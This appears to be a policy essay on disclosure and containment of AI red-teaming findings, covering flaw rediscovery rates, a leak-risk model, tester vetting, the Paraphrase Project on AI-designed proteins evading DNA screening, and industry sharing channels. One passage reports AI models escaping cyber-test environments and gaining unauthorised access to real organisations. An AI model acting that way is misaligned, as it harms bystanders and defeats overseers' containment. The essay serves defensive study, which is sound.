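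The attackers' skill also matters. Lewis and colleagues argue that defenders can share an easily discovered hazard widely when there are a few sophisticated attackers, because those attackers probably know it already. They consider it risky to publicise even an obvious idea when there are many unsophisticated attackers, since many of them would never have thought of it. Expert 9 is less worried about unsophisticated attackers, arguing that they couldn't do much with the idea.

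The historical record so far supports Expert 9's view. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the national security analyst Peter Bergen recounts how Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars, yet killed only 13 people in its subway attack. The Islamic State once controlled more people than live in New York City but never managed an effective programme. By contrast, a man with a gun and no terrorist training killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as a professional biological weapons researcher had killed by sending anthrax through the post.

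Bergen nevertheless expects AI and synthetic biology to lower the barriers, partly because terrorists are often well educated. He cites interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, which had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not weapons of mass destruction. He also cites a test of 27 AI models in which 15 gave information about such weapons beyond what was publicly available. If models increasingly provide the skill, Expert 9's reassurance will apply to fewer people.

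The experts' other disagreements are mostly about who should hear about a danger once someone finds it. Expert 7 believes secrecy hides serious mistakes in ideas about threats, because only a small circle can check them. Expert 5 complains that companies screening orders for synthetic DNA don't get a full list of the sequences the government considers dangerous. On the other side, Expert 8 is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then publish another explaining how to misuse it. Expert 11 worries about attention hazards in particular, and notes that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret.

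One could give the screening companies their list, as Expert 5 wants, and still avoid the broad public discussion that Expert 11 fears. Expert 4 raises the harder question of how much effort malicious people are likely to make. Expert 4 has no good numbers for this, and the other experts offer none.

### How often people rediscover software flaws

The best measurements of rediscovery come from computer security, where records often show who found a flaw and when. Three studies reached quite different conclusions.

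In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted that looking for software flaws was worthwhile. He reasoned that if researchers were depleting a program's flaws, they should find fewer as the program aged. He saw no clear decline, which suggests that many flaws remain and that two people seldom find the same one. In that case, finding and announcing a flaw mostly tells attackers about something they would have missed, and they can use it against anyone who is slow to install the fix. Rescorla inferred that rediscovery is rare from the rate at which flaws were found, and did not count rediscoveries directly.

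RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, 2017) analyzes a private collection of more than 200 ways to exploit flaws that the software's makers did not know about. It estimates that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were found independently by at least two parties within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

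The two rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. The RAND researchers could record a rediscovery only if it became public, so they would have missed a rival government that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues could count duplicate reports to the software's maintainers. They also looked at popular products that many researchers were attacking at once, often with similar tools. The owners of a private collection presumably preferred flaws that others were unlikely to notice.

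Neither rate measures the chance that attackers will find a particular misuse route. Many of the people who report the same browser flaw are honest, so a rate that includes them overstates the danger, but the rate also leaves out discoveries that attackers keep secret, which makes it too low. The period that matters also varies. A bypass may be useful only until the next model comes out, whereas attackers might have decades to think of a misuse route that works with every model.

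The higher rate is probably the better guide for bypasses, because thousands of people attack the same few chatbots and many know the same tricks. Even 5.7% a year could be far too high for a route that takes an unusual combination of knowledge.

All three studies predate the widespread use of AI to find flaws, and no comparable estimate seems to account for it. AI could well make rediscovery more common, because people who ask the same model may get the same suggestions, as the students in the pandemic exercise at MIT did. A model that helps an outside tester find a new route may help an attacker find the same one soon afterward.

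A developer could estimate how likely attackers are to discover a method on their own without waiting for an attack. After a tester reports a new kind of fraud, staff could give the model the same open-ended brief 20 times, without mentioning the report, and count how often it suggests that fraud. If it does so in six runs, attackers who ask a similar model will probably find the fraud soon. If it never does, they may still find it some other way, but the developer has less reason to think that others already know about it. Trying this with biological weapons would be unwise, because each run could produce another dangerous idea.

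### Routes that nobody can patch

Finding a flaw before attackers do is useful only if someone can act on it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) consider when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers gain little if they would have had the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Defenders gain more if publication leads many people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and is easy to spread.

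Software flaws usually meet these standards, since a company can write a patch and send it to its users. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research. Misuse of AI often exploits people and institutions, which are harder to fix than code. A developer can train its model to resist a bypass, but the school and every other school would have to change how they mark essays to deal with faked drafts.

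Bakerlee and Alexanian think that many biological threats are of this kind. They also doubt that learning about a specific threat would often change what defenders should do. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly would help against a wide range of diseases, and people can work on these without imagining new threats. They therefore advise against brainstorming new ways to cause harm with biology, including by red-teaming. They generally discourage it even in small groups of highly trusted people, because it is hard to tell who deserves trust. Their examples include Aldrich Ames, a vetted CIA officer who spied for Moscow.

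They make an exception for red-teaming AI models. As of March 2024, the published biology exercises seemed fairly responsible to them, partly because the results could lead directly to better safeguards or new policies, and partly because the exercises tested whether AI makes known routes easier rather than trying to discover new ones. An exercise designed to discover new biological routes would lose the second justification, and perhaps the first if the developer could not close the routes that testers found. The exception in effect covers uplift trials and contests to find bypasses.

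The objection to this advice is that nobody can tell whether a threat is fixable before finding it. The mousepox result looked like a threat with no fix, but it still prompted useful work on drugs. Crawford and colleagues add that attackers don't avoid thinking about dangerous ideas, so if defenders never discuss a scenario, they won't be prepared for it. Expert 9 has direct experience of this from the synthesis of horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. The expert decided to publicise the danger because governments could act on it but were not paying enough attention.

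These replies are a good reason to have some specialists examine such threats in secure surroundings, but not to ask a hundred outside testers to do so. For most catastrophic biological harms, only a small group of people could act on a new idea, and a developer can consult them without first collecting ideas from a crowd.

### The twenty-fifth person

Keeping a secret also requires everyone who knows it to stay silent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the person who takes it will tend to be the one who most overestimates its benefits. Bakerlee and Alexanian give the example of a dangerous idea that twenty-four people have thought of and kept to themselves, but that a twenty-fifth can spread irreversibly.

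Suppose that releasing a finding would be a mistake, and that each of 25 testers judges this correctly 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them gets it wrong and publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. A tester could make this mistake without being malicious or unusually careless, for example by believing that the developer is ignoring a serious problem and that only publicity will force it to act.

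Something similar seems to have happened with a virus in New Zealand in 1997, when a few people who disagreed with an official assessment made it irrelevant. Crawford and colleagues believe that farmers smuggled in a rabbit virus and released it after the authorities had refused to approve it for pest control.

The same problem affects the decision to hold an exercise. If five developers consider an open-ended search for ways to misuse a model in biology and four decide it is too dangerous, the fifth may go ahead because it underestimates the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the judgement of others who could act, instead of relying on their own. Before starting, a developer could ask its competitors and a government institute whether they think the search is too dangerous.

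Consultation works less well if everyone consults the same few people. Expert 7 thinks that a small number of specialists have gained a lot of influence by invoking information hazards, and that they make too many mistakes to deserve it. If any one of them could veto a disclosure, the most pessimistic would block disclosures that the rest correctly thought useful.

### A simple model

The following model, which does not come from the literature, combines these considerations for a single misuse route that a red team might find. Let *a* be the chance that attackers would find the route without help. Let *f* be the chance that the developer, once it knows about the route, fixes it in time, and let *l* be the chance that the finding leaks before a fix.

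If the red team doesn't find the route, the chance that attackers get it is *a*. If the red team does find it, attackers can get it in two ways. It may leak, with probability *l*. Or it may stay secret but unfixed until attackers find it by themselves, with probability (1 − *l*)(1 − *f*)*a*. Discovery therefore lowers the risk if

*l* + (1 − *l*)(1 − *f*)*a* < *a*

Moving every term that contains *l* to the left gives *l*(1 − (1 − *f*)*a*) < *fa*, and so

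*l* < *fa* / (1 − (1 − *f*)*a*)

The table gives the highest chance of a leak at which discovery is still worthwhile.

| Chance that attackers find the route unaided | 10% chance of a fix | 50% chance of a fix | 80% chance of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 3% | 4% |
| 30% | 4% | 18% | 26% |
| 80% | 29% | 67% | 76% |

For an ordinary bypass, attackers might have a 30% chance of finding it and the developer an 80% chance of fixing it. The developer can then tolerate a 26% chance of a leak. For an obscure biological route, with a 5% chance that attackers find it and a 10% chance of a fix, the limit on the chance of a leak is about 0.5%. If the developer has no chance of fixing a route, the limit is zero, because finding the route can only add risk.

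These limits restrict how many people can know about a finding. Suppose each person who learns of it has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The developer could then tell 29 people about the bypass without the chance of a leak passing 26%, but it could not safely tell anyone about the biological route. If each person's chance of leaking were 0.1%, it could tell five people about the biological route.

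All of these numbers are guesses, and the calculation wrongly treats them as independent. A route that takes a year to fix could leak at any point in that year, so the routes with the lowest limits will often be the most likely to leak. The calculation also treats a leak today as no worse than attackers discovering the route ten years from now.

For a single route, severity doesn't affect the limit, because the harm is the same however attackers learn of it. Severity matters a great deal when a search could find several routes. Suppose testers discover the obscure biological route and 99 minor frauds, and each finding has a 5% chance of leaking. Attackers have an 80% chance of finding each fraud on their own, and the developer has a 50% chance of fixing it. The search lowers the chance that attackers get any given fraud from 80% to 43%, but raises their chance of getting the biological route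 from 5% to about 9%. It does more harm than good if the biological route would do more than about 860 times as much harm as one of the frauds, which it easily could. It would be better to search for frauds with an open-ended brief that excludes biological weapons.

The model also assumes that all attackers are alike. Suppose skilled attackers have a 60% chance of finding a route on their own, and unskilled attackers a 2% chance. If discovery brings an 80% chance of a fix and a 10% chance of a leak, it reduces skilled attackers' chance of having the route from 60% to 21% but raises unskilled attackers' chance from 2% to 10%. This is a good trade if only skilled attackers could carry out the plan, but it may be a bad one if anyone could and thousands of unskilled people would like to.

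A search that finds nothing can still create an attention hazard, which the calculation leaves out. A developer that announces a large prize for misusing its model in some obscure field shows attackers that it is worried about that field, even if nobody wins. Biology is already a well-known concern, so another contest about it probably reveals little. The danger is greater for subjects that attackers haven't considered. For those, a developer could recruit testers privately and leave the subject out of its publicity.

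Finally, the model counts only the benefit of fixing the route that testers found. If a developer's existing checks on its users would stop most attackers anyway, finding the route is less useful than the model implies. But one alarming result may also lead a developer or a government to pay for a defence that works against many routes, including some that nobody has thought of. The mousepox researchers had no fix for what they found, so under the model they should not have looked, but that calculation leaves out the benefit of the drugs.

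## Keeping findings from attackers while getting them fixed

A finding is less likely to leak before somebody fixes the problem if fewer people learn of it and the organiser chooses them more carefully. Ahmad and colleagues recommend controlling information, restricting access and disclosing findings responsibly. Most of these precautions also make it harder to find anything new, so an organiser has to decide how much discovery to give up for each.

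### Where findings leak

Any tester may learn something dangerous, so organisers check applicants' backgrounds before recruiting them. For the gravest subjects, it would be reckless not to. But the applicants who pass most easily have a university post and two good referees, and they probably think much as the staff do. If forty applicants each had an independent 1% chance of finding a particular form of misuse, admitting only ten of them would cut the chance that at least one finds it from 33% to about 10%. The loss would be greater if the thirty turned away were those who think least like the staff.

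A confidentiality agreement excludes fewer people, although it may put off researchers who need to publish. It deters testers who have money or a reputation to lose, but not those who mean harm. It can also expire too soon. In one of the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which testers must protect for as long as they remain secret. A way of misusing a model could easily stay dangerous for more than two years, and unless it counted as a trade secret, the contract would no longer stop testers from disclosing it.

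The brief can leak too, and a list of the harms a developer fears most would be very useful to an attacker. The obvious precaution is to tell testers only what they need to know. In an open-ended search, withholding the list doesn't make the findings less novel, because testers can't copy from a list they haven't seen. The drawback comes later, when testers have to check the listed routes. An organiser can give each team a different part of the list, but then nobody may notice that an item in one part could be combined with an item in another.

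Harmless stand-in tasks, such as the television spoilers in NIST's pilot, keep dangerous material out of both the brief and the model's answers, but testers using them will miss any method of misuse that depends on the details of the real task. If the school asked testers to make its homework assistant reveal the endings of novels as a stand-in, none of them would discover that it helps pupils fake rough drafts.

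During the session, the organiser has to decide whether testers may see one another's work. Suppose forty testers share everything with each other and with three staff, and each of these 43 people has an independent 1% chance of leaking a given finding. The chance of a leak is then about 35%. If only the finder and the three staff know, it is about 4%. Vetting would have to be very good to reduce the risk as much, since halving each person's chance of leaking would only lower the 35% to 19%. Keeping testers apart also keeps their ideas independent. The drawback is that testers with different expertise, such as a locksmith and a nurse, can't combine their partial ideas.

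When secrecy between organisations stops two teams from comparing their findings, they also can't estimate how many misuse routes both have missed. But one trusted judge could read both lists and publish only the length of each and the number of routes that appear on both, which is all a capture–recapture estimate needs.

Records of the session can leak as well. OpenAI gives some outside assessors zero data retention, so it doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. This removes one copy that somebody could steal, but it also removes OpenAI's record of failed and abandoned ideas. A locked room without internet access or personal devices would be safer still. However, testers there can't try out ideas that come to them outside office hours, and they will miss routes that require looking something up or using a second AI model.

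A secure environment also has to contain the model. In 2026, mistakes in setting up some cyber tests let models reach real organisations. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. OpenAI's models had earlier escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations and later resumed them. Such a test can harm bystanders even if no finding leaks, so organisers should check for themselves that the environment is isolated before testing starts.

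A tester's report of a finding may be the most dangerous document in the exercise. An organiser can split it so that managers see the harm and its severity, while only the judges and the people working on a fix see the method. The judges need the method to tell whether the finding is new. Turning findings into automated tests creates more copies of the sensitive details. In 2023, Anthropic wanted to build repeatable tests from its biosecurity experts' knowledge, but acknowledged that this information was likely to be sensitive. Anyone who stole such a test would get the experts' questions.

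### Anthropic's summary and its disclosure pilot

An organiser can delay publication, publish only a summary, or give the details to people who pass a check. In an early example from 2023, Anthropic published only general conclusions from a biology exercise involving more than 150 hours of work with specialists, because it considered the details highly sensitive. It reported that its models could sometimes give accurate, expert-level information about harmful biology. This was rare in most of the areas studied but more common in others, and larger models seemed more capable of it. Changes to training reduced the harmful answers, and filters made it harder to collect all the information an attacker would need.

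Anthropic did not say which areas it meant, how often the models gave such answers or how much the changes reduced them. It worried that, without safeguards, people might use models in this way within two to three years. Readers had to take this alarming prediction on trust, and another developer could do little with the summary except start its own exercise.

Anthropic gave governments and other AI laboratories more details, and announced that it was piloting a responsible disclosure process for developers and others to share such risks and ways to reduce them. There seems to be no public account of what became of the pilot. The Frontier Model Forum launched in the same month, July 2023, with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing safety information, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Anthropic is a member, so the Forum may have taken over the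 pilot's purpose, but this is only a guess, because the Forum's later updates on its own scheme don't mention the pilot.

### The Paraphrase Project

The fullest account of a flaw being fixed privately and then partly disclosed concerns companies that make DNA to order. These companies check their customers and use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools for designing proteins could disguise a known toxin from the screening software. The tools could do so, at least in computer tests. The harm was already known, but this way around the screening was new to the people responsible for it. Horvitz and Wittmann were outsiders, since neither worked for the companies whose defences they were testing.

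Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the work in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Four of them explained what happened before publication on a Microsoft Research podcast.

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Microsoft team finds the weakness and writes an internal report | Two DNA companies, a small group at a workshop and some US officials |
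| Within about two weeks | The main screening systems get a first fix | People who maintain those systems |
| Until mid-2024 | A larger team tries 72 proteins and improves the fix | Partners from industry and non-profits |
| About July 2024 | The team announces the weakness and the fix to the industry | An international consortium of DNA companies, which now has over 40 members |
| December 2024 | The team releases a preprint without the sensitive details | The public |
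| October 2025 | *Science* publishes a fuller version | The public, with the rest available on application |

*Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, says the first test involved four DNA companies, but Microsoft names two. The *Science* paper covers work with four, so the newspaper may have merged the first test with later ones. The Tech also reports that a White House biosecurity official brought the paper to the workshop and told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute it.

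The team then had to decide whom it could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. Jake Beal, whose group makes screening software, said there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This is a sensible way to choose whom to consult, but it gives too little weight to the idea for the experiment. Someone who could repeat it that quickly may never have thought of doing it, and until Horvitz asked his question, most people with these tools probably hadn't.

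Fixing the problem took much less time than deciding what to publish. Wittmann says all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two, and the team wrote its paper within a month. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what the paper should include. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the confidential work on tests and fixes took ten months, which presumably includes extending the first fix to other proteins.

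Some of the experts the team consulted wanted it to publish everything, while others urged restraint. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce, according to The Tech. Publishing only a summary also makes the findings less convincing. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, found that people committed to responsible protein design thought this work more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology, because it included data.

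The solution was to make the most sensitive material available only to approved researchers. For each item, the authors asked whether publishing it would make an attack easier than it already was for somebody with the free tools. They withheld the disguised sequences, a record of which ones the screening had caught, and the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit where Alexanian works, holds this material. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Those it approves sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to fund the scheme permanently.

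Alexanian explains that the committee looks for reasons to exclude applicants rather than making them prove they deserve to get in. Anyone with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, should usually succeed. The committee tells people why it refused them so that they can respond. Organisers could vet red teamers in much the same way. They would lose fewer unusual applicants if they published their grounds for exclusion and stopped demanding credentials.

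The fix was good, but the updated software still missed about 3% of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. A gap of this size matters less than it would in a chatbot's safeguards, because DNA companies also check who their customers are. Nobody made the proteins, so it isn't clear how many would have worked. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the first two companies to learn of the weakness, told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins. If attackers were unlikely to find the weakness by themselves, a leak could have done harm even with a quick fix, so the team was right to tell few people at first.

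*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026), a follow-up study, tested whether four of the updated tools could catch orders disguised in a further way. Two handled these orders without changes, and alternative versions of the other two did better than the originals. The follow-up also cites a laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggests that today's design tools may not be able to disguise a protein well enough to escape the updated software while keeping it working. Wittmann and colleagues nevertheless expect this type of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. IBBIS also controls access to the follow-up's sensitive data, so the arrangement has already been useful more than once.

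Few misuse findings will be this easy to handle. DNA companies controlled an important step on the route, they already had an industry body, and a fix existed. Anyone could download the AI tools, so nobody could have recalled them. The fix had to come from companies that hadn't built the AI, and a red team would not have reached those companies by reporting only to AI developers.

### Coordinated disclosure without a patch

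The Paraphrase team borrowed its procedure from computer security, where it is called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, who then confirm it and prepare a repair. If several companies have the same flaw, a coordinator tells all of them, so that the first company's patch doesn't alert attackers to a weakness in the others' products. The public is told afterwards, sometimes in less detail. There is normally a deadline, and the safe harbour proposal for AI testers would usually have them keep the details confidential for 90 days.

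A deadline stops a company from ignoring a report indefinitely. It works for many bypasses, but for a new misuse route it may do more harm than good. After 90 days, schools would still be marking essays in the same way, and an article on how to fake rough drafts would help cheats more than teachers. A 90-day deadline would also have been awkward for the Paraphrase team. Counted from its internal report of 27 October 2023, it would have expired in late January 2024, about six months before the team told the wider industry.

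A tester without a deadline has little leverage. A better rule might let the tester tell more people once a deadline passes, without publishing the method. After 90 days without action, he could take the report to a government institute. After 180, he could announce that there is an unfixed problem and say only what kind of harm it involves. Even that announcement could draw attackers' attention to the problem, so for the most serious harms he should go no further than the institute.

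Deciding when a problem is fixed is also harder than in conventional software. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that when an AI agent uses access it should never have had, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish. Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so a developer and a tester would have to agree in advance on what counts as fixed, such as no more than one successful attack in 1,000 attempts.

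### Findings with several owners or none

A bypass that works on one company's model often works on another's, as some of those in Gray Swan's contest did, but the tester may not be free to warn the second company. OpenAI's published contract terms for outside assessors define confidential information to include the assessor's own work product. An assessor who suspects that a competitor's unreleased model has the same weakness would probably need OpenAI's permission to tell the competitor.

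OpenAI could pass on the warning itself. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can tell each other about flaws in models, including bypasses, and about threats, which the Forum defines as attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them. They can also share what they learn about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as the ability to help with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards or plan red-teaming.

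Members have shared collections of bypasses and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biological and cyber prompts that could serve good or bad purposes. The Forum reports concrete safety improvements but gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check.

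The agreement leaves out other developers, such as xAI and all the Chinese companies, although the Forum plans to try sharing with some non-members. It also leaves out many kinds of misuse, such as a new way to cheat pensioners by making ordinary, polite requests to a model. This breaks no safeguard, attacks no model, and probably doesn't count as large-scale harm to society. The Forum defends its narrow scope by arguing that vague mandates overwhelm participants with low-value information. That may well be true, but the channel excludes most of the misuse routes that newcomers are most likely to find.

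Other channels are newer or cover something else, and none is an obvious place to report a fraud. The AI chipmaker NVIDIA announced an alliance in July 2026 to find, fix and disclose flaws in AI products, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not among its first members, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. In August the alliance proposed SAFE, an exchange that no single company would control, where organisations could confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the American government has set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities found by AI.

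| Finding | Who could act on it | Where to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass on one model | Its developer | The developer's form or bounty |
| Bypass on several models | Each developer | The Forum, through a member, but only for members' models |
| Disguised order for dangerous DNA | DNA companies | Their international consortium |
| Software flaw found by AI | Whoever maintains the software | The maintainer, or the American group for essential services |
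| New fraud using polite requests | Banks, police and AI developers | Nowhere obvious |
| Faked drafts of a bought essay | Schools and examiners | Nowhere obvious |

Compulsory incident reporting is unlikely to fill the last two rows. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, a specific event triggers the duty to report, but a red team usually finds a way to misuse a model before anyone has used it. The Forum would leave these early warnings to voluntary sharing. It also recognises that information can fail to reach the people who most need it if nobody has the job of receiving it.

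Organisers could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing recipients before an exercise starts. For each kind of harm they expect, they could find someone outside the AI industry who can act, such as a fraud investigator at a bank, and agree on a secure way to communicate. They also need a recipient for findings about unexpected harms. A government institute is probably the best choice, because it can work with several developers and may get an answer from a bank or ministry that would ignore an unknown tester.

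### Who benefits from secrecy

Measures that keep a finding from attackers also keep it from customers, regulators and other researchers. Researchers object that a company could use them to hide a weakness it has decided not to fix, or a result that ought to delay a launch. OpenAI's published terms give it considerable power to do so, because they make the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract confidential. Government control doesn't guarantee openness either, as the unpublished NIST report shows.

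OpenAI replies that non-disclosure agreements let it share confidential information that assessors need. It adds that METR, Irregular and Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) have published assessments after OpenAI reviewed them. These publications are good evidence that OpenAI doesn't suppress everything, but it could still have blocked other reports, and anyone who knew would probably have signed an agreement not to say so.

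The Frontier Model Forum gives a different reason for keeping some information from regulators. It argues that companies would share less if telling each other about a danger also triggered a duty to report it, so it wants to keep sharing separate from reporting. The Forum is probably right that companies would share less, but all six of its members could then know about a danger that no government had heard of.

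Outsiders could hold a company to account without seeing the most dangerous details. A developer could publish how many findings outside testers had reported, how severe they were, how many it had fixed and how long the oldest had been waiting. These figures could show, for example, that three serious findings were still open after a year. An auditor with access to the reports could confirm the numbers. OpenAI did something similar when outside assessors reviewed its worst-case tests of the gpt-oss models. It recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers.
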